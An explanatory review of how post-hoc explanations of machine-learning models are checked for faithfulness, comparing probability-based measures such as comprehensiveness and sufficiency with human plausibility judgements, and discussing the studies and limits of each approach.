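# Checking Post-Hoc Explanations Against a Model's Own Probabilities

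## Explanations, probabilities and the two ways of judging

A post-hoc explanation is an account of why a machine-learning model gave a particular output, produced after the output. A separate method may compute it from the trained model, or the model itself may write it when asked. People want these explanations largely because modern models are so large. Nobody can look at a neural network with billions of parameters and see why it classified a film review as positive. A clinician may want to know whether a diagnosis rests on medically relevant evidence, and a developer may want to know whether a classifier relies on an accidental pattern in its training data. United States law requires lenders to send rejected applicants a notice with the principal reasons. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) discusses a procedure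 from researchers at the bank Wells Fargo that uses an explanation method to pick those reasons.

An explanation can be wrong about the model. Researchers can check it by asking people whether it seems right, or they can test it automatically by altering the input, for instance by deleting the words the explanation marks as important, and measuring how the model's probabilities change. In *Unifying VXAI*, a review of 362 publications, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) call checks by people human-grounded and automatic checks functionality-grounded.

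### Three forms of explanation

An attribution gives each part of the input a number for its importance. In text, the parts are words or tokens, the word fragments that language models work with. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) lists several ways to get these numbers, including deleting each word in turn and noting the change in the output, and calculating how sensitive the output is to tiny changes in the model's internal representation of the word. LIME, a widely used method introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), makes many copies of the input with words deleted at random and gets the model's probability for each copy. It then fits a simple sum to these probabilities, in which each word present contributes a fixed amount, and gives more weight to copies close to the original. The fitted amounts are the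 attribution, so a LIME attribution already summarizes the model's probabilities as one number per word.

A rationale marks a subset of the input as the part that mattered, without assigning numbers to it. In *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016) trained one network to select pieces of a text and a second to predict from those pieces, which were meant to be short, coherent and sufficient for the same prediction. Their rationales are therefore part of how the prediction is made. A post-hoc rationale more often comes from an attribution, by keeping the words with the highest numbers and dropping the rest. Shanklin and colleagues point out that highlighting is ambiguous, because a highlighted word may be one that the prediction depended on or one that would have been enough to support it.

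A written explanation uses ordinary sentences, and the language model that gave the answer now often writes the explanation too. In what Sun calls predict-then-explain, the model produces an answer from the input, then an explanation from both the input and the answer. The explanation need not draw on whatever led the model to its answer. Chain-of-thought reasoning, in which the model writes out steps before it answers, is not strictly post hoc, but the steps may still justify an answer that other factors had already determined. Written explanations can also include facts that are not in the input, so there may be nothing in the input to delete.

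People give reasons in much the same forms. *Teach Me to Explain* (Wiegreffe and Marasović, 2021) reviews 65 datasets of explanations from human annotators and sorts their contents into highlights, free text and structured explanations. Researchers can compare a model's explanations with those in the datasets.

### Probabilities and log-odds

A classifier assigns a probability to each possible label and normally reports the most probable one. A language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, draws one, adds it to the text and repeats. Teaching slides from Stanford show how to use a language model as a sentiment classifier. The user writes a prompt asking the model for the sentiment of "I like Jackie Chan", ends it just before the answer, and compares the probabilities of "positive" and "negative" as the next word. A model's output distribution is the set of probabilities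 it assigns to all its possible outputs for a given input.

Tests of explanations usually reduce the distribution to one number, the score. Shanklin and colleagues stress that such a test uses no other information about the model. The score is usually the probability of the answer the model gave on the full input, and the tester keeps measuring that answer's probability as the input changes, even if another answer becomes more probable.

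The main alternative is the log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds p / (1 − p), where p is the probability. A probability of 0.5 has log-odds of zero. Probabilities are bounded by 0 and 1 while log-odds are unbounded, so the choice between them affects which changes look large. A fall from 0.99 to 0.90 is 0.09 in probability but about 2.4 in log-odds. A fall from 0.60 to 0.40 is more than twice as large in probability but only about 0.8 in log-odds. The choice cannot change the order of deletions from a single input, since log-odds rise whenever the probability rises, but it can change the order when a researcher compares or averages falls across inputs with different starting probabilities.

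### Faithfulness and plausibility

The usual definitions of plausibility and faithfulness come from Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people. Faithfulness is how accurately it reflects "the true reasoning process of the model". *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification* (2026) still starts from this distinction. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, use it to describe the explanations that language models write about their own answers as highly plausible but questionably faithful.

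An explanation can be faithful without being plausible, as an example from Ribeiro and colleagues shows. They trained a classifier to tell posts in an atheism newsgroup from posts in a Christian one, and it was right on 94% of posts it had not seen before. LIME's explanation for one prediction gave weight to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from the message headers and have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class, so the classifier could have relied on it. The explanation is absurd as an account of why a text is about atheism, and a reader who knew nothing of the training data might well reject it. But it was useful because, as far as anyone could tell, it was faithful to the classifier.

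A list with "God", "belief" and "church" on it would have looked fine to the same reader, but it would have been false if the classifier actually relied on header words. The reader would then have trusted a model that was likely to fail on text without such headers. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a judge who sees a prediction of reoffending together with a persuasive explanation, and they suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst thing the judge could receive. An odd-looking explanation is also hard to interpret because it may come from a faulty explanation method or from a faulty model, and Dembinsky and colleagues observe that people cannot confidently tell which.

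A probability test can begin to separate those two possibilities. *A Survey of Explainable AI* (2023) works through the arithmetic for a similar newsgroup classifier, where LIME gave "Posting" a weight of 0.15. Read as a change in probability, that weight implies that deleting the word should lower the probability of atheism from 0.58 to 0.43. But 0.15 is a weight in LIME's fitted sum, so the predicted fall is only as accurate as the fit. Finding the actual fall requires deleting the word and running the model again.

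### A worked example: "not bad"

Suppose a sentiment model gives the review "not bad" a 0.8 probability of being positive. Deleting one or both words leaves three other possible inputs, which are "not", "bad" and an empty input. The numbers are invented, but they follow the pattern one would expect from a model that has learned something about negation.

| Words the model receives | Probability of "positive" | Log-odds |
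|---|---|---|
| none | 0.5 | 0 |
| "not" | 0.4 | −0.41 |
| "bad" | 0.1 | −2.20 |
| "not bad" | 0.8 | 1.39 |

Two measures turn such a table into a judgement on a rationale. They come from DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven text datasets in which people had marked the supporting passages. With the probability of the predicted answer as the score:

- comprehensiveness = score on the full input − score with the rationale removed
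- sufficiency gap = score on the full input − score on the rationale alone

An explanation with high comprehensiveness counts as faithful, because removing the highlighted words lowered the model's confidence in its prediction. A negative value means that the model became more confident without them. A small sufficiency gap is also good, because the highlighted words alone then support the prediction nearly as well as the full text. DeYoung and colleagues call this gap "sufficiency", although lower is better, and other researchers reverse it so that higher is better. The word "gap" makes it clear that lower is better.

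If the rationale is "not", removing it leaves "bad" with a score of 0.1, so comprehensiveness is 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7. Keeping only "not" gives a score of 0.4, so the sufficiency gap is 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4. If the rationale is "bad", comprehensiveness is 0.4 and the sufficiency gap is 0.7, because in a two-word text removing one word is the same as keeping the other.

| Rationale | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency gap |
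|---|---|---|
| "not" | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| "bad" | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| "not bad" | 0.3 | 0 |
| nothing | 0 | 0.3 |

Of the two single words, "not" scores better on both measures. The last two rows are harder to interpret. Highlighting the whole phrase gives a perfect sufficiency gap but a much lower comprehensiveness than highlighting either word, since removing the phrase leaves an empty review, which still gets 0.5, while removing "not" leaves "bad", which gets 0.1. Highlighting nothing also gives a better sufficiency gap than highlighting "not". *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (Carton, Rathore and Tan, 2020) proposes reading both measures against the fall from the full input to the empty one, here 0.3, because no rationale should do much worse than an empty one. Highlighting "bad" does worse by 0.4, because half of a negated phrase can push the prediction in the wrong direction.

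The same interaction affects attributions. Deleting one word at a time gives "not" 0.7 and "bad" 0.4. A sum fitted to all four rows as in LIME, but with equal weights, gives "not" 0.3 and "bad" exactly zero, because adding "bad" lowers the score by 0.4 when it stands alone and raises it by 0.4 after "not", and the fit averages the two. That sum misses each of the four probabilities by 0.2. DeYoung and colleagues apply the two measures to an attribution by first reducing it to a rationale made up of the top-ranked words. They set the number of words to the average length of the human highlights in each dataset, so a test on probabilities can still depend partly on human judgments. They also average over several cut-offs, from the top 1% of tokens to the top 50%. With a cut-off of one word, both attributions for "not bad" select "not".

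A person would probably highlight the whole phrase, since neither word is praise by itself. Someone told to mark the word that carries the opinion might choose "bad". Both are sensible readings of the English, but the two measures assess what influences this particular model, and "bad" ranks below "not" on both.

Real highlights show the same mismatch. Carton and colleagues evaluated human rationales on six datasets with four kinds of model and found that they did not necessarily score well. In one fact-checking example, the claim was that the album *No Way Out* came out in 1997, but the annotators did not highlight the album's title. Given only the highlighted words, the model assigned almost no probability to its original answer, a sufficiency gap of 0.995. In another example, the annotators marked only one of two insults in a comment. Deleting the marked insult lowered the probability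 of "personal attack" by only 0.001 because the other insult was still there. These omissions are arguably annotator errors, but in other cases the highlights were reasonable and the model had not learned the rule that people would apply.

The two ways of judging can also rank explanation methods differently. On film reviews, DeYoung and colleagues compared LIME with attention weights, the numbers that set how much each word contributes to a network's summary of the text. Attention agreed better with human highlights (0.417 against 0.280, where 1 would be perfect), while LIME had the higher comprehensiveness (0.187 against 0.129). But on e-SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, LIME scored higher on both measures.

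The probability measures can also disagree with each other, even when the rationales are the same length and no input can either raise or lower the score depending on the others, the two features that might explain the awkward rows for "not bad". Shanklin and colleagues construct such a case. Their model has four inputs, adding an input never lowers the score, and both rationales contain two inputs. After rescaling to probabilities, one rationale has a comprehensiveness of 0.75 and a sufficiency gap of 0.65, and the other has 0.95 and 0.70. The second is more faithful by comprehensiveness but less faithful by the sufficiency gap.

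### The question

Is the output distribution the right standard for faithfulness, a usable proxy for it, or neither?

Treating the model's probabilities as the right standard assumes that faithfulness concerns only how those probabilities respond to inputs. Two models could both produce the four probabilities for "not bad", one by storing the phrase in a list of idioms and the other by reversing its estimate of whatever follows "not". We couldn't distinguish them from those four probabilities, though we might by testing "not awful". But if the two models agreed on every possible input and still worked differently inside, any explanation faithful to one would, on this view, be equally faithful to the other. Some definitions lean towards this view. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) characterises a faithful explanation as one that helps an observer predict what the model will do on related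 inputs, a property known as simulatability.

If the probability distribution is only a proxy, faithfulness concerns the model's computation itself, and a change in probability is evidence about that computation, as a temperature is evidence about an illness. This evidence could be good enough to rank two explanations, even though the computation is what people ultimately want to know about. Whether it is good enough depends on whether researchers can read the probabilities reliably, and whether the explanations that score well are the true ones in cases where the truth is known.

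A model's probability distribution might also fail as a way to check explanations. Deleting "not" from "not bad" leaves ordinary English, but a long review with a fifth of its words missing is unlike anything people write. A fall in the score might then reflect the strangeness of the text more than the importance of the missing words. The distribution might also be more useful for checking some forms of explanation than others, because a tester can delete a highlighted word from the input but can't do anything as simple with a paragraph that the model wrote about itself.

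## Studies in which people judge explanations

Some researchers ask participants how convincing an explanation is. Others compare the explanation with words that annotators highlighted beforehand. A few ask participants which explanations are faithful. This requires an answer key, and the study's value depends heavily on where the key came from.

### What an annotator can know

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful, because anyone who understood the model well enough to check the explanation would not need it. For similar reasons, they argue, people cannot write correct explanations by hand to use as a reference. They also advise against relying on human-provided labels when testing faithfulness, because an explanation method has to account for a model's mistakes as well as its successes, and human labels introduce assumptions about what the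 model should have done.

An annotator asked to highlight the words that explain a classifier's verdict on the review "not bad" would probably mark both words. The classifier might have stored the phrase as an idiom, reversed its estimate of whatever follows "not", or merely learned that very short reviews tend to be positive. The highlight would be the same in all three cases because it depends on the text and the annotator's English, but an explanation that is faithful to one of these models would be wrong about another. Expertise in the subject doesn't help much here. A radiologist knows where pneumonia shows up on an X-ray, but a classifier may have reached its answer from something else in the image.

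### Ratings of how convincing an explanation is

Researchers have often judged explanations by looking at them. Han, Ektefaie and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ignorance Bliss?*, note that the papers introducing two popular attribution methods for images, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients, supported them partly by showing that their heat maps looked cleaner than those of other methods. (A heat map colours the regions of an image by their importance.)

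The best-known warning against this practice is *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, by Adebayo and colleagues (2018). They replaced the trained weights of image classifiers with random numbers, which destroys what a model has learned, and recomputed the heat maps. Some methods produced nearly the same heat map as before, with the object's outline still clearly visible. A heat map that barely changes when the weights are randomized cannot show what the model learned, however sensible it looks. Dembinsky and colleagues cite the paper among their evidence that people struggle to judge explanations by inspection.

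Formal ratings are more systematic, but they still record the rater's own view of the case. *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* (Jin and colleagues, 2023) reanalyses the largest set of expert ratings discussed here, which came from the same team's earlier study of 35 neurosurgeons ("XAI" is short for explainable AI). For each of 25 brain scans, the surgeon graded the tumour as high or low, saw a model's grade with a heat map, rated from 0 to 10 how closely the highlighted area matched their clinical judgement, and gave a final grade. The mean rating was 6.45 for the 649 decisions in which the surgeon's final grade matched the model's and 3.82 for the 95 in which it did not.

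Jin and colleagues take this as indirect evidence that plausible explanations make doctors more likely to accept a model's suggestion. The causation could partly run the other way, since a surgeon who already thought the tumour was high-grade may have rated a heat map supporting that grade more favourably. They adjusted for how easy each scan was, but that would not remove this problem. In either case, the rating scale measured the surgeon's judgement of the tumour, which a surgeon could give without any idea of how the model worked.

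Prior beliefs can also distort comparisons between explanation methods. González, Rogers and Søgaard (2021), in *On the Interaction of Belief Bias and Explanations*, studied two common designs for human evaluation, using explanations based on a model's gradients (its sensitivity to small input changes). They controlled for participants' prior beliefs by including models of varying quality and inputs designed to fool the model. With these controls, a different method performed best. Rankings from studies without such controls may therefore depend a good deal on how well each explanation fits what readers already expected.

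A persuasive written explanation can also change the belief that the rater is supposed to report. In *Arguments that Alter Minds*, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025) collected 3,000 human ratings of how plausible answers to common-sense questions were. Average ratings rose when raters saw a language model's argument for the answer and fell when they saw one against it. The model wrote arguments for both sides on request, so they could persuade people without showing why any model had chosen the answer.

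The usual ratings are rather crude even as measurements of plausibility. Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that a lay reader may find technical vocabulary convincing, but a doctor would notice the flawed reasoning, and they recommend taking the rater's expertise into account. They also object to treating one person's explanation as the standard in subjective tasks. Two annotators may disagree about whether a post is hate speech, or agree that it is and give different reasons.

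### Comparison with highlighted words

Highlights take less work than ratings because researchers can collect them once and reuse them for every new method. Jin and colleagues cite a review of papers from 2014 to 2020 that proposed new explanation methods. Of the 181 papers with a quantitative evaluation, 68 (37.6%) used plausibility, the most common of the twelve criteria. HateXplain, a collection of social media posts labelled for hate speech, is a typical source of highlights. Its annotators marked the parts of each post that could justify their own decisions, and the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) describes these marks as possible "ground-truth explanations". A classifier trained on the same posts could have learned different cues, even if the marks accurately reflect the annotators' reasons.

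Agreement with human highlights could still be useful if it correlated with faithfulness in practice. A model trained on human labels has presumably learned some of what people know, so one might expect at least a weak association. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, looked for one on e-SNLI, the dataset of sentence pairs with human highlights. For each of three language models, they took the top 20% of tokens from an attention-based attribution and from a gradient-based one. They measured overlap as the number of tokens in both the attribution's top 20% and the annotator's highlights, divided by the number in either.

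For faithfulness they used a win rate, the share of random token sets of the same size that preserved the model's score less well than the chosen tokens did. Across the examples for each model and attribution, the correlation between overlap and win rate was close to zero:

| Model | Attribution | Correlation | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Attention | 0.016 | 462 |
| GPT-2 | Gradient | −0.018 | 493 |
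| DeepSeek-7B | Attention | 0.033 | 370 |
| DeepSeek-7B | Gradient | 0.019 | 487 |
| Mistral-7B | Attention | 0.016 | 351 |
| Mistral-7B | Gradient | 0.012 | 485 |

None of these correlations is distinguishable from zero. With about 400 examples, the study had an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.14, so it could easily have missed a smaller one, as Basu and Chakraborty acknowledge. But even at a correlation of 0.14, overlap would account for only about 2% of the variation in win rates. The results are therefore fairly good evidence against a relationship strong enough to be useful in practice, at least on this dataset.

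Two features of the measurement could have hidden a somewhat stronger relationship. The attribution always selects 20% of the tokens, while annotators mark as many as they like. If the attribution selects four tokens and the annotator marked two, the overlap cannot exceed 0.5, even when those four include both of the annotator's. The win rate is also noisy for any single example, which pulls the correlation towards zero. The comparison would be worth repeating with matched lengths and on several datasets.

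Researchers have also tried to train models so that their explanations match human highlights. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) tests several of these training methods on image classifiers that could rely on a planted shortcut. Training for agreement with human highlights could improve a perturbation-based measure of faithfulness, but less consistently than it improved plausibility. A different training objective made models rely less on the shortcut but lowered the measured faithfulness of their explanations. Both results suggest that a model can learn to use better evidence without its explanations becoming more accurate.

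### Asking people which explanations are faithful

A master's thesis from LUT University in Finland seems at first to settle whether people can detect faithfulness. Aziz (2026), in *Assessing the trustworthiness and acceptability of explanations for machine learning*, had eight participants judge 100 classifications of possible hate speech. The classifier was BERT, a language model from 2018. Participants saw each case in four versions:

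- BERT's output alone
- an explanation written by a GPT model
- a GPT explanation written with knowledge of BERT's label
- a GPT explanation that also drew on importance scores from SHAP, an attribution method

Raters scored plausibility, faithfulness and trustworthiness on five-point scales, for 9,600 ratings in all. Their faithfulness ratings had almost no correlation with measured faithfulness (every r was below 0.03, with p above 0.43).

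However, the study counted an explanation as faithful if it matched the words that human annotators had highlighted in HateXplain, whether or not BERT had used those words. The near-zero correlation therefore shows that the eight raters' scores did not track the annotators' highlights, but not whether the raters could have recognised a faithful explanation. The 9,600 ratings also all came from these eight people, so the effective sample is much smaller.

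The thesis's result about trust is more solid, because trust can be compared with whether the classification was correct. Average trust in wrong classifications was 96–98% of average trust in correct ones. Adding the SHAP scores raised perceived faithfulness by about 0.17 points but did not help participants identify the explanations that matched the highlights.

Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, derived their answer key from the models' own behavior. They studied chain-of-thought reasoning, which readers often treat as an explanation of the answer. To test whether one sentence in the reasoning depended on an earlier one, they deleted the earlier sentence, kept everything else, and had the model write the later sentence again. If its meaning changed, it had depended on the deleted sentence. They turned off random sampling so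 that only the deletion could cause a change. Another language model judged whether the two versions meant the same thing, and they discarded borderline cases.

Eighty people with university degrees each answered 50 questions about reasoning that two models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3, produced on 15 easy school mathematics problems. For each question, they chose which of four earlier sentences in the reasoning a later one depended on. They averaged 29.0% correct, where guessing would give 25%, and the best participant got 48%. Neither a background in science or engineering nor spending longer on a question made a detectable difference. On half the questions, at least 50% of participants chose the same sentence, but that choice was right only 40% of the time.

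One question concerned a runner who does three 60-metre sprints three times a week. The later sentence was "Each sprint is 60 meters", and the right answer was the remark "Hmm, let me break this down step by step", although the earlier sentence giving the length of a sprint is the obvious candidate. Without that remark, the model began by saying that it should perhaps first find something, instead of stating the length.

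The example also suggests a limit to the study. Participants may have looked for the sentence that supplied the information, while the test counted any change in what the model wrote next, including a change of order. They had a fair chance, since the instructions explained the deletion and they saw how the altered sentence would begin, but part of the task they failed was predicting how a model's prose continues from one sentence to the next. Participants scored 37.8% on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning and 20.9% on Qwen-3's, which is worse than guessing, and this gap is hard to interpret for similar reasons. I think the study is good evidence that people cannot see the dependencies in such text by reading it, but weaker evidence about whether the text as a whole misdescribes how the model reached its answer.

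### Trust among laypeople and experts

Han and colleagues told participants how faithful each explanation was, so participants didn't have to detect it themselves. They asked 22 computer science students and 22 doctors whether they would recommend or reject each of a series of image classifiers. Each classifier came with a heat map and an "F-score" from 0 to 1. The score was supposed to show how often a simple model built from the explanation gave the same or similar output as the classifier on slightly altered inputs. The classifiers were imaginary. Han and colleagues drew the heat maps in Adobe Illustrator, over either a relevant or an irrelevant part of the image, and assigned F-scores that were either very low or very high.

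One task was to tell two lung conditions apart on X-rays, where the doctors were the experts. Another was to tell male from female monarch butterflies, which Han and colleagues taught the students but not the doctors. Answers ranged from −2 (reject) to 2 (recommend). The table gives the average change in a participant's answer. The two figures in each cell show how that change depended on the other factor.

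| Participants and task | Relevant instead of irrelevant region (high F-score / low F-score) | High instead of low F-score (relevant region / irrelevant region) |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors, X-rays (experts) | 1.81 / 1.11 | 0.82 / 0.11 |
| Students, butterflies (experts) | 1.50 / 1.05 | 0.50 / 0.05 |
| Students, X-rays (laypeople) | 0.23 / 0 | 0.32 / 0.09 |
| Doctors, butterflies (laypeople) | −0.10 / 0.25 | 0.45 / 0.80 |

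Experts cared a great deal whether the heat map covered the region they would have looked at. All eight tests of this effect were statistically significant, including four from a third task that both groups had learned. One doctor wrote that seeing the heat map in the right place was "more important than any F value stats". This result is worrying because it suggests that experts may not discount a plausible explanation even after they learn that it is unfaithful.

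Han and colleagues also conclude that laypeople base their trust on faithfulness, but the evidence is thin. Only one of the four relevant tests was significant, and on X-rays the F-score affected the students less than it affected the doctors. The paper gives its significance threshold as 0.0001, although the stated calculation, 0.05 divided by 36 tests, comes to about 0.0014. The one significant result for laypeople (p = 0.00077) is below 0.0014 but not below 0.0001.

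### The case against plausibility as a criterion

Jin and colleagues argue that plausibility is a poor measure of faithfulness, and that choosing the most plausible explanation method would be a mistake even if all the available methods were reasonably faithful.

Jin and colleagues argue that plausibility depends on both the model and the explanation method. Training a classifier to attend to the same features as people may improve its predictions and make its heat maps more plausible, without any change to the explanation method. If a developer instead keeps the classifier fixed and picks the method with the most plausible heat maps, those heat maps will look more plausible for wrong predictions as well as right ones. They call a plausible explanation of a wrong prediction misleading. Among 16 methods applied to brain-scan classifiers, those with higher average plausibility also produced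 more misleading explanations. This correlation follows partly from the definition, since an explanation must be plausible to count as misleading, but that doesn't reduce the practical danger.

They also prove a result about people and models working together. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time and a doctor 80%, and the doctor accepts half of the model's suggestions without regard to whether they are correct. The pair will be right 85% of the time. No rate of acceptance can take them above 90%, so using the model alone would be more accurate. Explanations that are equally plausible for right and wrong predictions don't help the doctor tell which suggestions to accept.

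The doctor and the model together can be more accurate than either alone only if the doctor accepts correct suggestions sufficiently more often than incorrect ones. If the doctor accepts 95% of the correct suggestions and 30% of the incorrect ones, and the doctor's errors are independent of the model's, the pair is right about 94.7% of the time. So plausibility can be valuable when explanations of correct predictions are more plausible than explanations of incorrect ones.

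Favouring plausible explanations can also hide the faults that explanations are meant to expose. Jin and colleagues imagine a classifier that recognises a bee by the flower it sits on. A heat map over the flower, with a caption naming it, would be easy to understand and would show a developer what had gone wrong, but it would get a low plausibility score.

Their most general argument is less convincing. They draw a causal diagram in which faithfulness depends on the explanation and the model, while plausibility depends on the explanation and human knowledge, and infer that the two are independent once the explanation is known. This assumes that human knowledge has no other connection with the model, which is doubtful for a model trained on human labels. Even if faithfulness and plausibility were independent given the explanation, they could still be correlated across many explanations. Whether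 they are correlated is an empirical question, and the near-zero figures from Basu and Chakraborty support the conclusion better than the diagram does.

### Why usefulness still needs human testing

Even a perfectly faithful explanation will not help a doctor or a loan applicant who cannot understand it, and measuring the model's probabilities will not reveal the problem. Jin and colleagues call experiments with human users the gold standard for testing whether explanations are useful, and regard automatic measures as a cheaper approximation that can never replace them. Dembinsky and colleagues agree, but keep such experiments separate from tests of faithfulness.

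To test whether an explanation is useful, researchers need a user, a task and an outcome they can check, such as the share of a model's errors that doctors catch or the number of planted biases that developers find. Asking people whether they like an explanation is a different test. Participants can also try to predict the model's outputs from its explanations, and researchers can check these predictions against the actual outputs.

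However, success on a practical task does not show that an explanation is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a hypothetical system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation and would make better decisions, even though every highlight would misrepresent what the model used.

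Herrewijnen and colleagues write that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation, but in this example that depends on the action. Someone deciding whether to accept an answer could benefit from the invented system, because its highlights carry a hidden signal about correctness. A developer who tried to repair the model by changing how it handles commas would be wasting their time. Herrewijnen and colleagues therefore want researchers to test usefulness as well as faithfulness, not instead of it.

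## Arguments for and against the output distribution as the standard

Human judges usually know the subject but not the model, whereas a model's probabilities come from the model itself. The probabilities are also easy to collect, since measuring a rationale's comprehensiveness takes one extra run of the model and no annotators. This works just as well when the prediction is wrong.

A fall in probability also gives the kind of graded answer that Jacovi and Goldberg call for in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. They argue that researchers should ask how faithful an explanation is, rather than whether it is faithful. An explanation is simpler than the model, so it leaves something out, and a determined critic can always find an input on which it fails. Sun instead uses a version of comprehensiveness that records only whether each deletion changed the predicted label. With two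 labels, a fall from 0.99 to 0.55 would be recorded as no change, although the model has gone from near certainty to close to a guess.

Finally, a probability test can provide evidence against an explanation that readers find plausible. Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, trained a model to answer multiple-choice questions about a passage, and it got 65.7% of them right. They then replaced every question with an empty string. The model kept its original answer 64.0% of the time, and in most of those cases its probability for that answer fell by less than 0.1. An explanation that highlighted the question would look sensible to a reader, but for many of these examples the probabilities give good reason to doubt it.

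### Same outputs, different steps

Two hypothetical programs take the name of a US city and output a probability for each state capital. The first looks up the city's state in one table and the state's capital in another. The second has a single table that lists a capital for every city. Both give the right capital a probability of 0.98 and split the rest equally among the other 49. If they receive no city, both give every capital 0.02. Their output distributions are the same for every input.

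Suppose two programs give the same output probabilities for every prompt. The first looks up a city's state and then that state's capital, while the second stores the capital separately for each city. The explanation "it worked out that Dallas is in Texas, then gave the capital of Texas" is true only of the first program. But any score that a tester computes from the outputs alone must be the same for both, whichever perturbations the tester chooses. The difference also matters in practice, because if Texas moved its capital, a programmer would have to correct one entry in the first program and an entry for every Texan city in the second.

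Jacovi and Goldberg found that many tests of faithfulness rely on the assumption that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. Jacovi and Goldberg state this assumption but don't defend it, and the two programs are a counterexample to it.

An experimenter could tell the programs apart by overwriting "Texas" with "California" between the first program's two steps. That program would then answer "Sacramento", while the second has no such step to change. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) describes a real experiment of this kind by Lindsey and colleagues, who asked the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. When they replaced an internal feature that seemed to represent Texas with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". Šekrst and Geld regard this as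 the best available kind of check because it can refute the explanation. If the feature had not represented Texas, replacing it would probably not have had the predicted effect.

Even this experiment relied on outputs, since Lindsey and colleagues measured the effect of the replacement from the model's answer. They also located the Texas feature using a second, more readable network that imitates the original. Researchers judge such an imitation partly by whether its outputs match the original's, so the same problem also applies to the imitation. The work also took a great deal of human effort for a single prompt.

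How much the objection matters depends on what the explanation is about. "The answer depends on the city" is a claim about behavior, and it is true of both programs. A loan applicant who wants to know which change would have led to approval doesn't need to know the model's inner steps. The objection is decisive against using probabilities to define faithfulness for explanations that describe those steps, but it is much weaker for attributions and rationales that only identify what the output depends on.

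In its pure form, the objection also requires two models that agree on every input, including strange ones. Large networks with different mechanisms will usually disagree on some input, although a tester still has to find it. Agreement on ordinary inputs is a much weaker condition. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) showed this in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* by raising comprehensiveness on film reviews from 0.18 to 0.89 without changing the model's predictions or explanations for normal text.

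### Same labels, different attributions

*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) seems at first to bear directly on this objection. Thackshanaramana trained five models on each of 24 datasets. Four were built from decision trees, and the fifth was a logistic regression, which adds up weighted features. For test cases where all five models gave the same label, Thackshanaramana computed attributions with SHAP, which averages each feature's effect on the output over the different orders in which the features could be added, and compared models in pairs by rank correlation. The correlation is 1 if two models rank the features in the same order of importance and −1 if they rank them in reverse order.

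The correlation was below 0.5 in 35.4% of the 93,510 comparisons. It averaged 0.676 between two tree models and 0.415 between a tree model and the logistic regression. For criminal defendants in the COMPAS dataset whom both kinds of model rated high-risk, the main factor was prior convictions in one tree model's attributions and age in the logistic regression's.

However, these models only agreed on labels, and only on the test cases. One model might have given a defendant a 0.51 probability of reoffending while another gave 0.99. Thackshanaramana points out in a proof that SHAP values depend only on a model's outputs and the distribution of the data. The two programs for state capitals would therefore get identical SHAP values, no matter how different their inner steps are. When two models get different values, it is most likely because their outputs differ on some of the altered inputs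 that SHAP uses.

Some of the gap may also come from the measurement, because different algorithms computed the values for the trees and for the logistic regression. When Thackshanaramana repeated the comparison on five datasets with LIME, the gap between the two averages shrank from 0.261 to 0.078.

The experiment is therefore better taken as evidence that labels are too coarse to stand in for the output distribution. It doesn't show that the distribution misses differences in mechanism. It also raises a problem for Jacovi and Goldberg's rule, derived from the assumption about reasoning, that a method is unfaithful if it explains two models differently when they make the same decisions. If "decisions" means labels, the rule would count a method as unfaithful for reporting a real difference between the models.

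### Passing by construction

When researchers test a model's predictions, they keep the right answers hidden from it. Zhou and Shah (2022), in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, point out that the usual tests of explanations hide nothing from the explanation method. Everything that goes into a comprehensiveness score comes from the model, which the method can query, so it can compute the score in advance and pick the explanation that does best.

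The simplest case is occlusion, which deletes each word in turn and uses the fall in the model's score as that word's importance. One common test makes the same deletions and checks whether the falls rank the words in the same order as the attribution does. Occlusion gets a correlation of 1 because the test compares its numbers with themselves. In Zhou and Shah's comparison on film reviews, the next best method was LIME, with 0.527.

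Ju and colleagues make the point more generally. A test that alters the input and measures the effect is itself a kind of attribution method, so they argue that it measures how similar two attribution methods are. They compared three methods on sentences from film reviews. Leave-one-out is another name for occlusion. Marg replaces each word with likely alternatives from a language model, and HEDGE scores a phrase after replacing the rest of the sentence with blank padding. Each method came first on the test that altered the text in the way most like its own:

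| Method | Test deletes important words | Test replaces important words | Test pads unimportant words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.541 | 0.378 | 0.935 |
| Marg | 0.477 | 0.391 | 0.928 |
| HEDGE | 0.466 | 0.324 | 0.978 |

Higher numbers are better, and they are comparable only within a column. A researcher could have made any one of these methods score highest by choosing which test to use.

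Zhou and Shah searched directly for the word ordering with the best combination of comprehensiveness and sufficiency gap. Their search reached a comprehensiveness of 0.740 and a sufficiency gap of 0.020, compared with 0.682 and 0.033 for LIME, and took slightly less time. If faithfulness consisted only of these two measures, there would be little reason to use any other method.

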